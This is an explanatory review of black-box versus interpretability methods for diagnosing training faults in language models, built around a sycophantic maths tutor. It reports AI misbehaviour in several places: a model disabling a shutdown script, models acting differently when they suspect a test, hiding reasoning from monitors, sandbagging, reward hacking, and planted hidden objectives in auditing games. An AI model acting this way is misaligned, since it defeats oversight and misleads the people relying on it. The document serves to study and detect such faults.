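# Interpretability versus behavioural debugging of training problems in AI models

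## Training faults and the tools for debugging them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers choose its data, rewards and training procedure rather than programming its behaviour line by line. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs score well. The trained model sometimes does things no one asked for, such as flattering its users or reproducing fragments of private configuration files. A training fault is an unwanted behaviour or weakness that a model acquired from its data, its rewards or the training procedure.

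Developers can debug such a fault with black-box or white-box methods. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. White-box methods use its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given text), gradients and weights. Interpretability research studies these internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of the field's mechanistic branch as understanding how a network reaches its decisions, well enough to predict or control what it does. Which approach works better depends a good deal on the part of debugging involved, and also on how the fault arose.

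### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the finished models. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code, then on 100 billion more that the team had picked to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

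Nobody reads all the data in a training set this large. *No Second Run* (2026) describes pilot runs in which AI agents monitored a model's replies to greetings and common questions and noticed recurring patterns. One problem came from a set of files containing sensitive information and repetitive configuration text, which had accidentally entered the training data and reappeared in the model's output.

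Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into an assistant. The model trains on pairs of a question $q$ and a good answer $y$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token of the answer. (Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, set out this loss and those of the later stages.) The loss falls when the model imitates, and it draws no line between the content of an answer and its manner. If most of the examples open with a compliment, the model learns to open with a compliment.

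Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to the same question, $y^+$, which a rater preferred, and $y^-$, which the rater rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model drifts from the copy. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The pair records which answer was preferred but not why, so training can also increase any trait that tends to be more common in preferred answers, such as length or warmth.

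In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a program or a second model scores them. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, including those that score well by exploiting a flaw the reward's designers overlooked, which is called reward hacking. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) runs stages with mechanically checkable rewards before stages judged by a model, to limit how long training is exposed to reward hacking.

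The stages can also repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RL for reasoning famous, went through SFT, RL, SFT again and RL again. The second round of SFT used the best outputs of the first round of RL, so a quirk the model learned from a reward can come back as training data.

All this makes it easy to blame the wrong training stage. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, is usually attributed to preference training, because human raters like agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by running three sycophancy benchmarks on three open model families after every major training stage. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the score after SFT was already at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score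 in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the benchmark that counts how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion, the largest increase for Olmo 3 (11.7 points) came from the last stage, RL with verifiable rewards, which is not an obvious source of sycophancy. Human raters' preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because a sizeable part of the SFT data came from commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training.

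### Five tasks

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model into a maths tutor for schoolchildren, and after a routine update the tutor begins to praise wrong answers. When a pupil writes that 18 − 12 = 5, for example, the reply starts with "Great thinking!" The developers do not know that the cause is a new batch of SFT dialogues in which human tutors opened every reply with praise, whatever the pupil had written.

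Debugging the tutor involves five separate tasks. The developers have to notice the fault and measure how often it occurs. They have to explain what the model is doing, on which inputs and, if possible, through what internal mechanism. They also have to trace the fault to the data or the reward that caused it. Then they have to repair it and check that the praise has gone and nothing else has broken.

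A method can be excellent at one of these tasks and useless at another. For example, a vector that switches off the praise may not help identify the batch that caused it, and ranking the batch responsible at the top of a list doesn't fix the model by itself. The company could also fix the tutor by rolling back the update, without anyone explaining what went wrong.

### The tools

The basic black-box tool is the behavioural evaluation, a set of prompts with a scoring rule that measures how often a model does something. When scoring requires judgement, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or classify texts. To find the causes of a behaviour, developers can use data ablation, in which they remove or replace part of the training data, retrain the model, and measure what changes. Data ablation requires the training data and the means to retrain, but it counts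 as black-box here because it doesn't involve examining the network's internals.

A coarser kind of white-box tool treats the activations as points in a space. At each layer the network holds a long vector of numbers $h$ for every token. Collect a set $D^+$ of texts that show some behaviour and a set $D^-$ of texts that do not, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

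The result is a difference-of-means direction. To see how strongly a new text expresses the behaviour, project its activation onto the direction,

$$s(x) = (h(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat v,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over some reference sample. In two dimensions, if praising replies average (3, 1) and plain ones (1, 1), then $v$ is (2, 0) and $\hat v$ is (1, 0). With $\mu$ at (2, 1), a new reply at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. Its second coordinate, however large, drops out, because the two sets did not differ there.

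A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses either the direction $\hat v$ with a threshold or a set of weights that a developer fits to labelled activations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha \hat v$. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. Gradient scores are also coarse tools. They use gradients to estimate how much a training example contributed to an output. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how the model would change if one example were missing from the training data.

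Subtracting one average from another nearly always yields some vector, whether or not the model uses it, so a direction needs a test. Yang and colleagues steered their three models on 20 open-ended prompts and had a judge rate the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised the score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 23.0 to 49.5. Olmo 3's score barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2. The title of *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a plain failure for a related behaviour, giving in when a user pushes back. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares steering vectors with ten random ones, which is a sensible control.

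Detailed mechanistic tools try to break the network into its parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, ideally matches one concept that a person can name. The dictionary is large because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as comparing the pupil's number with the correct one and setting the tone of the reply. Sharkey and colleagues contrast reverse engineering, which starts from the network's parts and tries to work out what each is for, with probing, which starts from a concept and looks for the corresponding place in the network.

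Probes are white-box tools because they need access to a model's internals. In comparisons with SAEs and circuits, however, they usually serve as the simple baseline that the more elaborate method has to beat, since a few hundred labelled examples and one pass through the model are often enough to build one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning first, and designing something more complex only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites a case from Anthropic in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Tools from different groups can also be combined. For example, *EvalRx* (2026), an automated system for diagnosis and repair, analyses the consistency of a model's answers alongside its attention patterns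 and internal representations.

### The tutor, task by task

The tutor's fault shows in its replies, which gives black-box tools an advantage in detecting it. A developer can write a few hundred wrong pupil answers and count the replies that contain praise, but counting them accurately is harder than it sounds. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, put two commercial models through short dialogues in which a student defends a misconception and presses the tutor to agree. The tutors gave in about 14 per cent of the time. But of 4,529 replies, one LLM judge flagged 634 and the other only 120. The researchers read the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and classed 520 as giving in. They also reclassified as giving in 10 of 98 replies that neither judge had flagged. If that share held for all unflagged replies, the true rate would be above 20 per cent.

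Excessive praise is hard to identify because pupils often deserve praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure the praise in a reply and subtract the amount warranted by the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. Against human labels, their metric reached an AUROC (the chance of ranking an excessive reply above an acceptable one, with 0.5 for guessing) of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for a general-purpose LLM judge.

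White-box tools could help here too. Developers could screen live traffic with little compute by projecting every reply onto a praise direction, but they would have to suspect praise before collecting the contrasting examples needed to find that direction. With an SAE, they could compare replies from before and after the update and sort the features by how much their activity changed, without suspecting a particular cause. This works only if the SAE's dictionary contains a suitable feature. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have one.

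To explain the fault, the developers would want to know whether the tutor gets 18 − 12 wrong or can get it right but praises the pupil's answer of 5 anyway. They can start by asking it for 18 − 12 with no pupil in the conversation. If it replies 6, they can rule out a simple inability to do the subtraction. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) describes a black-box test for a different explanation, gaps in the training data. Developers add the evaluation items to the training set and check whether the failure persists.

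Directions in a model's activations can separate behaviours that look alike in its outputs. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true one, and praise. In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction (cosine about 0.99), but by layer 25 their directions were nearly orthogonal (about 0.07). Praise remained nearly orthogonal to both throughout. Projecting the tutor's replies onto all three directions would show whether the update had changed praise alone. A circuit might reveal where the information that the pupil is wrong fails to affect the tone, but the company probably does not need to know this, because a batch of dialogues caused the problem.

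Data ablation gives the most direct answer when tracing a fault to the training data that caused it. If one of 32 batches is responsible, developers can find it in five retrainings by halving the list of candidates each time, but this would not work if several batches were partly responsible. Scoring the data takes much less compute. Yang and colleagues projected samples from each training stage's text datasets onto their sycophancy direction, and in every model family the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. They caution that a high projection suggests a cause without proving one. The caution is warranted because they built the direction from the answer-letter token in multiple-choice opinion questions, but applied it to averages over whole responses. The top datasets also contained many words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may be tracking cheerfulness as much as deference.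 For the tutor, the same method would probably rank the responsible batch near the top, along with some that are merely cheerful, and one or two retraining runs could then identify the cause. An SAE feature specific to undeserved praise would give a shorter list, if one existed.

Good records also help trace bad text to its source. The agents in *No Second Run* went through more than 30 processing stages in six data pipelines to find where the bad text had entered. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model in advance to associate its outputs with tags for their data sources.

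The simplest repair is to delete or rewrite the batch and retrain. *Programming with Data* (2026) automates a version of this. An LLM judge diagnoses each failure, and the system generates new examples aimed at it, mixes them with a sample of the old data so that the model does not forget other skills, and restarts training from the same base model. Steering is quicker, since subtracting a praise direction needs no retraining, but it could also remove the praise for correct answers, which a tutor for children ought to keep. The praise direction in the 2025 experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues does not distinguish deserved from undeserved compliments. The company would have to build its direction by contrasting praise for wrong answers with praise for right ones, which would work only if the model represents the difference. Editing a circuit could in principle cut only the faulty connection,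 but the company would have to find it first.

The developers then check the repair with behavioural evaluation, using prompts that played no part in it. These prompts should also cover subjects other than arithmetic. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, praised excessively in 0.3 per cent of its replies to chemistry questions and 41.9 per cent of those on moral reasoning, so a clean result in one subject is weak evidence about another. A probe can serve as a second check if it uses a different direction from the one the developers used to make the repair.

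### Yardsticks

Accuracy means something different for each task. A praise detector is accurate if its labels match those of careful human readers. A tracing method is accurate if retraining without the data it identifies removes the fault. Researchers often test methods on faults they have deliberately trained into a model, because they then know the correct diagnosis.

Training costs vary enormously by stage. Ettinger and colleagues give the hardware and hours for the larger Olmo 3 model. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, the main pretraining run comes to just under $2 million and a single SFT run to about $18,000. Many organisations can afford to repeat SFT a few times to test a hypothesis, but almost nobody repeats pretraining for that purpose. SAEs add their own costs, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

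Methods also differ in the access they need. A customer of a commercial model may see only its replies. Probes and steering require the weights, and data ablation requires the training data, which most developers of otherwise open models do not release.

Side effects are unintended changes that a repair makes to other behaviour. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered for praise in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, praise shifted by 38.8 percentage points on average across layers, and the more affected of the two kinds of agreement shifted by 7.9. In the larger Qwen model, the figures were 9.3 and 0.4. Steering had a weaker effect on praise in Qwen but also a smaller side effect, which a comparison of repairs that reported only the change in praise would have missed.

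Behaviour on cases that no one foresaw is the hardest to measure. An evaluation covers the situations its writers thought of, but training can affect behaviour well beyond them. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on bad examples in one narrow area leads it to behave badly in many others. If the tutor's developers test it only on wrong sums, they will not find out whether it has also begun to praise bad essays.

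## The arguments for and against looking inside the model

The tutor's developers could find, trace and repair its fault without looking inside the network, because the praise appears in the replies and they could test a retrained copy to see whether it had gone. The argument for internal diagnosis is that other faults are harder to deal with this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

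Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent years on a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year they have turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including the search for root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but it puts more weight on trying simple methods first, even when they don't involve the model's internals. Both of these prominent teams now defend internal methods as useful for particular tasks rather than as a route to a complete account of the network, and most of the argument is over which tasks those are.

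### One behaviour, several causes

Suppose an agent disables a script that would have shut it down. It may have misread which of two instructions took priority, in which case a clearer prompt is enough. Or it may have acted to keep itself running, which is a much more serious problem. Training it on examples of obedient shutdown might then suppress this one behaviour without removing the cause, which could still affect what the agent does in other situations.

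A smaller case, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), shows what internal evidence can add. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

Several things could explain the drop. The threatening context might change which answer the model represents as true. The model might work out the right answer and deliberately give the other one. Or something might stop it from retrieving the right answer at all. The score doesn't show which explanation is correct, because although it is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, a model that deliberately gave the wrong answer to half the questions would score about the same.

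The researchers therefore looked at the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. How strongly a head draws on an earlier token depends on a score $q \cdot k$, where the network computes the query $q$ at the current token and the key $k$ at the earlier one. If both are roughly sums of contributions from features, the score splits into pairs:

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j} q_i \cdot k_j .$$

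This makes it possible to find which pair of features lowers the score. The researchers found harm-detection features on the key side and a refusal feature on the query side. Together these reduced the heads' attention to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

If this account is right, teaching the model more facts would not help. It would be better to train it on examples in which it openly declines to answer instead of giving a wrong letter. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The 93 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because suppressing refusal should restore the right answers under almost any theory in which the model withholds them, deliberately or not. The attention scores better distinguish these theories. Before looking inside the model,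 the researchers had ruled out ignorance simply by asking the questions without the threat.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind's team used only black-box methods to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The researchers told it that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished the set, and they left the shutdown script where the model could disable it. Sometimes it did so, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with allowing the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They did not go on to use white-box methods, because they had their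 answer and such work was expensive on a model of that size.

The premise that one behaviour can have several causes is plainly true, then, but it doesn't follow that developers need internals to tell the causes apart. Take two hypotheses about the cause, $H_1$ and $H_2$. A prompt $x$ separates them if they predict different outputs $y$:

$$P(y \mid x, H_1) \neq P(y \mid x, H_2).$$

If developers can write such a prompt and judge the result, they can diagnose the fault from outside. If no input separates the hypotheses, the difference never affects what the model does, and they can ignore it. Internal evidence matters most when the possible causes would produce different behaviour on inputs that the model will meet in use but that its developers cannot reproduce in a test. Gemini's compliance, for instance, is what one would expect either of a confused model or of one that wanted to keep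 running but had recognised that it was in an experiment. The written reasoning makes the second explanation much less likely, provided that it is a good guide to the model's actual reasoning.

### Faults that nobody thought to test for

The argument that interpretability could find faults that no evaluation covers goes back at least to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021), which testingthewaters (2026) quotes at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Elhage and colleagues observed that the makers and users of large models still discover problematic behaviours years after training. They suggested that reverse engineering might be a more systematic way to find these behaviours, perhaps even before a model is built.

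Google DeepMind's team is generally unenthusiastic about SAEs, which did poorly in several of its comparisons with simpler tools, but it still considers them useful for discovery. Researchers have used SAEs to extract a hidden goal from a model, and to find that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. A linear probe would not have suggested either idea, because someone has to choose the concept before building the probe.

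But activations exist only for text that somebody runs through the model. If nobody shows the tutor a bad essay, any feature for praising bad essays stays inactive, and a developer studying the tutor's activations on arithmetic has no reason to notice it. The choice of dataset also affects how difficult interpretability is, as the title of the post by testingthewaters indicates. The weights don't depend on the input, but researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it, so they still need the right texts. White-box methods can therefore reveal more about each prompt, but they help much less with choosing which prompts to try.

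Black-box methods can check very large numbers of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for break-ins by Claude models during security tests. Anthropic's researchers scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. By then they knew what they were looking for, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. Such a search can find faults in situations no test-writer imagined, but only if they leave a trace in the text.

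### Reasoning that models do not write down

The best black-box evidence about causes is often the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. The shutdown experiment depended on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

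One of these properties is that a model has to write out its working to solve hard problems. The institute measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. Anthropic found a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey describes as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

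These findings show what models can do, but not how often they leave out something important in ordinary use. When the institute also told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the study has no figures on how common such omissions are without an instruction. An agent on a long task also leaves a record of its actions, whatever it writes about them. All this matters little for a fault like the tutor's, but it matters more when the diagnosis depends on why the model acted, as it does for the cyberattacks and cover-ups that Lindsey gives as a reason for Anthropic's change of course.

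A related worry is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute found that models sometimes change their behaviour when they are being monitored. Suspicion of a test also seems to have distorted Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

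This is probably the best single example for the white-box side, because the behavioural evaluation had failed and its score did not show it. The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness, or lower, because steering can disturb a model in other ways. A comparison with unrelated directions of the same size is needed to tell how much of the rise comes from that disturbance. A black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic, which works until the model learns to spot those too.

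A newer tool doesn't require anyone to suspect evaluation awareness in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat h .$$

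Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, so the description has to contain information about the activation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

They had good reason to check, because the describing model can draw inferences of its own and report something that the activation does not contain. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and the blogger yogesh highlights it in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). A reader also cannot tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description. A developer who distrusts a model's written reasoning would then be relying on text from another model, with different weaknesses. That is still useful, since two unreliable sources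 that fail for different reasons are better than one. But 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's post, reports that Anthropic considers white-box monitoring too unreliable to be the main defence, though able to catch some problems that black-box monitoring misses.

### Judging a repair by its results

Developers want a model that behaves well. The tutor's pupils need the praise to stop, whether or not anyone understands the mechanism behind it. On this view, a fault that developers can easily provoke and recognise is a standard machine-learning problem. They can collect examples, mark the good and bad answers, and train on them. A steering vector or an edited circuit has to work better than that procedure, which is well tested and improves whenever the data improves.

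This argument seems right for faults like sycophancy, but it depends on developers being able to trust their measurements. Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on its alignment tests, so more training against them could not have improved the score, but it could well have made the model better at recognising the tests.

It also leaves out the cost of choosing among repairs. Without a diagnosis, developers have to try the candidates one by one. At the prices for Olmo 3, five attempts at SFT would cost about $90,000, which a well-funded company might prefer to pay rather than take on a research project. Five attempts at pretraining would cost nearly $10 million. Internal diagnosis could be very valuable for pretraining even if it only ruled out a few candidates, and even though the final test of the repair would still be behavioural.

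Sceptics add that interpretability has contributed little to the progress of AI so far. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls this unfair and lists counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising a network's internals to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) led to better designs for another type of network. These are real successes, but most of the list concerns better architectures, which are poor evidence about whether diagnosing a model's internals can repair an unwanted behaviour.

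### Simple methods first

Google DeepMind's team accepts that internals are sometimes necessary but thinks that researchers turn to them too early. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and then trying the methods that take the least effort. The advice comes partly from the team's regret about how it studied SAEs, which occupied much of its 2024. It judged them largely by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but later concluded that it had learned far more from trying them on concrete tasks, and it cut back its SAE work.

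Whether a method is simple depends on the tools a group already has. The team says a company that can already trace circuits in its model should do so routinely, whereas an outside group would have to build the tools first.

yogesh objects that this arrangement slowly removes the reason for doing interpretability. One can score a piece of research by how much it teaches about the model, or by how far it moves a chosen metric. A study of internals costs more than a black-box study, and if the two compete on the metric, the studies that survive will be those that beat the baseline, whatever they explain. A commenter on the DeepMind post makes a broader version of the complaint, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for.

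The team replies that a proxy task can itself measure understanding, for example if researchers must uncover a goal that someone has hidden in a model, or make a prediction that could turn out false. It concedes that undirected, curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much of this research there should be, but they think the field already does too much because researchers enjoy it. By DeepMind's account, Lindsey's team works somewhat differently, exploring a puzzling behaviour with whatever tools are available and using objective tasks mainly to check the findings at the end.

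yogesh's objection matters little to someone repairing a broken model, because the metric is what they want to improve, but it matters more to someone deciding what to fund. A comparison of black-box and white-box methods may not hold for models outside it. DeepMind could settle the shutdown case with little effort because Gemini 2.5 Pro's written output showed what was confusing it. If later models' output shows less, starting with the easiest method will more often lead to white-box work, and someone will need to have developed the tools by then. Good results on proxy tasks may also fail to carry over to the real problem. The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a poor benchmark and miss strategic deception.

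### Causes that lie in training

A different objection is that both camps are studying the wrong thing. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a finished model is a snapshot of a process, and that a scientific explanation has to show why the process produced the behaviour. Most work on circuits describes the computations in one model, often at a single checkpoint. It can show how the tutor comes to praise a wrong answer, but not that a batch of training dialogues was responsible, because the batch is not in the network.

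Findings from one model may not carry over to the next. Biderman and colleagues point out that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features, and that researchers who find a circuit in one model usually don't know whether it exists in a larger model or in a second training run. A developer who repairs a circuit by hand may have to find it again after the next update.

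But their main objection is to patching models after training, and it applies equally to black-box repairs. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model's bias. Further fine-tuning can also be superficial. Researchers have undone safety training by fine-tuning on harmless data, and bypassed it by putting a request in the past tense. The objection therefore applies to adding a new round of examples on top of the faulty model, but not to rewriting the tutor's bad batch and retraining from the earlier model.

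Internal evidence can still narrow the search when developers trace a problem to its training data. In Anthropic's multiple-choice experiment, developers who saw the refusal feature would know to check the refusal data rather than the chemistry or biology data. Researchers can also use interpretability to follow a model through training, and Biderman and colleagues count such work among the most promising in the field. For example, researchers have found that induction heads form abruptly early in training.

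The tutor's developers could do something similar by measuring a praise direction at every checkpoint of the SFT run and noting which batches came just before it grew. They would need saved checkpoints and a record of the data order. A company with both probably also has the resources to retrain without the suspect batch, so the internal measurement would mostly save it a few runs.

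## Tests on models with deliberately planted faults

When developers study a real fault, such as the tutor's praise, they can't look up its true cause. If an SAE points to one cause and a long conversation with the model points to another, they have no sure way to tell which is right. Researchers therefore test these tools on models with planted faults, which they call model organisms by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology. One group trains a known behaviour into a model, and often trains the model to deny it as well. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then search for it with different tools, and each tool's score is the share of searches that correctly identify it. Researchers also plant faults to test methods for tracing a behaviour to its training data.

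Suppose investigators who can only chat with a model find its planted fault in 40 of 100 searches, and investigators who can also read its activations find it in 60. The 20-point difference is an estimate of how much reading the activations helps. It holds for that fault, planted in that way, and for investigators with the same prior knowledge. Both conditions matter a great deal, and work on image models had already shown that prior knowledge does.

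### Early tests on image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the background, and when shown backgrounds without animals, it still gave the matching label 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then applied feature attribution methods, which score each pixel by its contribution to the output and display the scores as a heat map. The heat maps highlighted the background. They helped much less with a different bug, where the researchers had flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures. The heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network that had learned the correct label.

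Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling such classifiers. They saw the pictures, the predictions and the heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. A sound network got median ratings of 3 or 4. The network that relied on backgrounds got 2 or 3, and some participants would have recommended it. When participants firmly rejected a faulty network, they mostly relied on its wrong predictions, which they could have seen without a heat map.

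In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) varied what the investigator knew. They trained one network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after stamping a hospital's tag on every X-ray from one age group. Other networks relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background. Someone who suspected the tag and had tagged X-rays could confirm the suspicion with a heat map or with concept activation, a method that measures how far an output depends on a concept the user supplies. For someone with only ordinary X-rays, the explanations gave no reliable sign of a problem. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not use. In a blinded study with 200 participants, no method helped those who had not been warned about possible cues. Among those who had been warned, only concept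 activation helped, and only when the cue was visible.

This is a serious problem for debugging, because the developer often doesn't know what to suspect. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues therefore tested methods that need no example of the fault. They planted 12 trojans, which are hidden rules linking a trigger to a wrong label. One made the network tend to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. Nine synthesis methods generated or assembled images that pushed the network towards the wrong label, and 1,000 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, and no single method got people above 50 per cent. People who saw the output of all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also tested 16 attribution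 tools on pictures that already contained the trigger, and these struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

Casper and colleagues also warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so real bugs may be harder to find than planted ones. The same concern applies to language models.

### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) held a contest between teams. They gave a language model a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it adversarially to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

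The contest popularised several tools that later studies compare. SAEs helped uncover the objective. Two black-box tricks got around the model's training not to reveal it as an assistant. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue plain text with no chat formatting. Three of the four teams succeeded, but this doesn't show how much each tool contributed, because every team played only once and had several methods available. The same people can't play again because they now know the answer.

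*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest to identify models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was again not enough to identify these models. The result seems to favour white-box methods, but the study covers only ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate detection rates. The researchers also caution that finding a fault after learning which models have it is weak evidence that the same technique would have found it without that knowledge.

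AI agents can replace the human teams. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat the search hundreds of times and change one tool at a time.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, producing 56 variants. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

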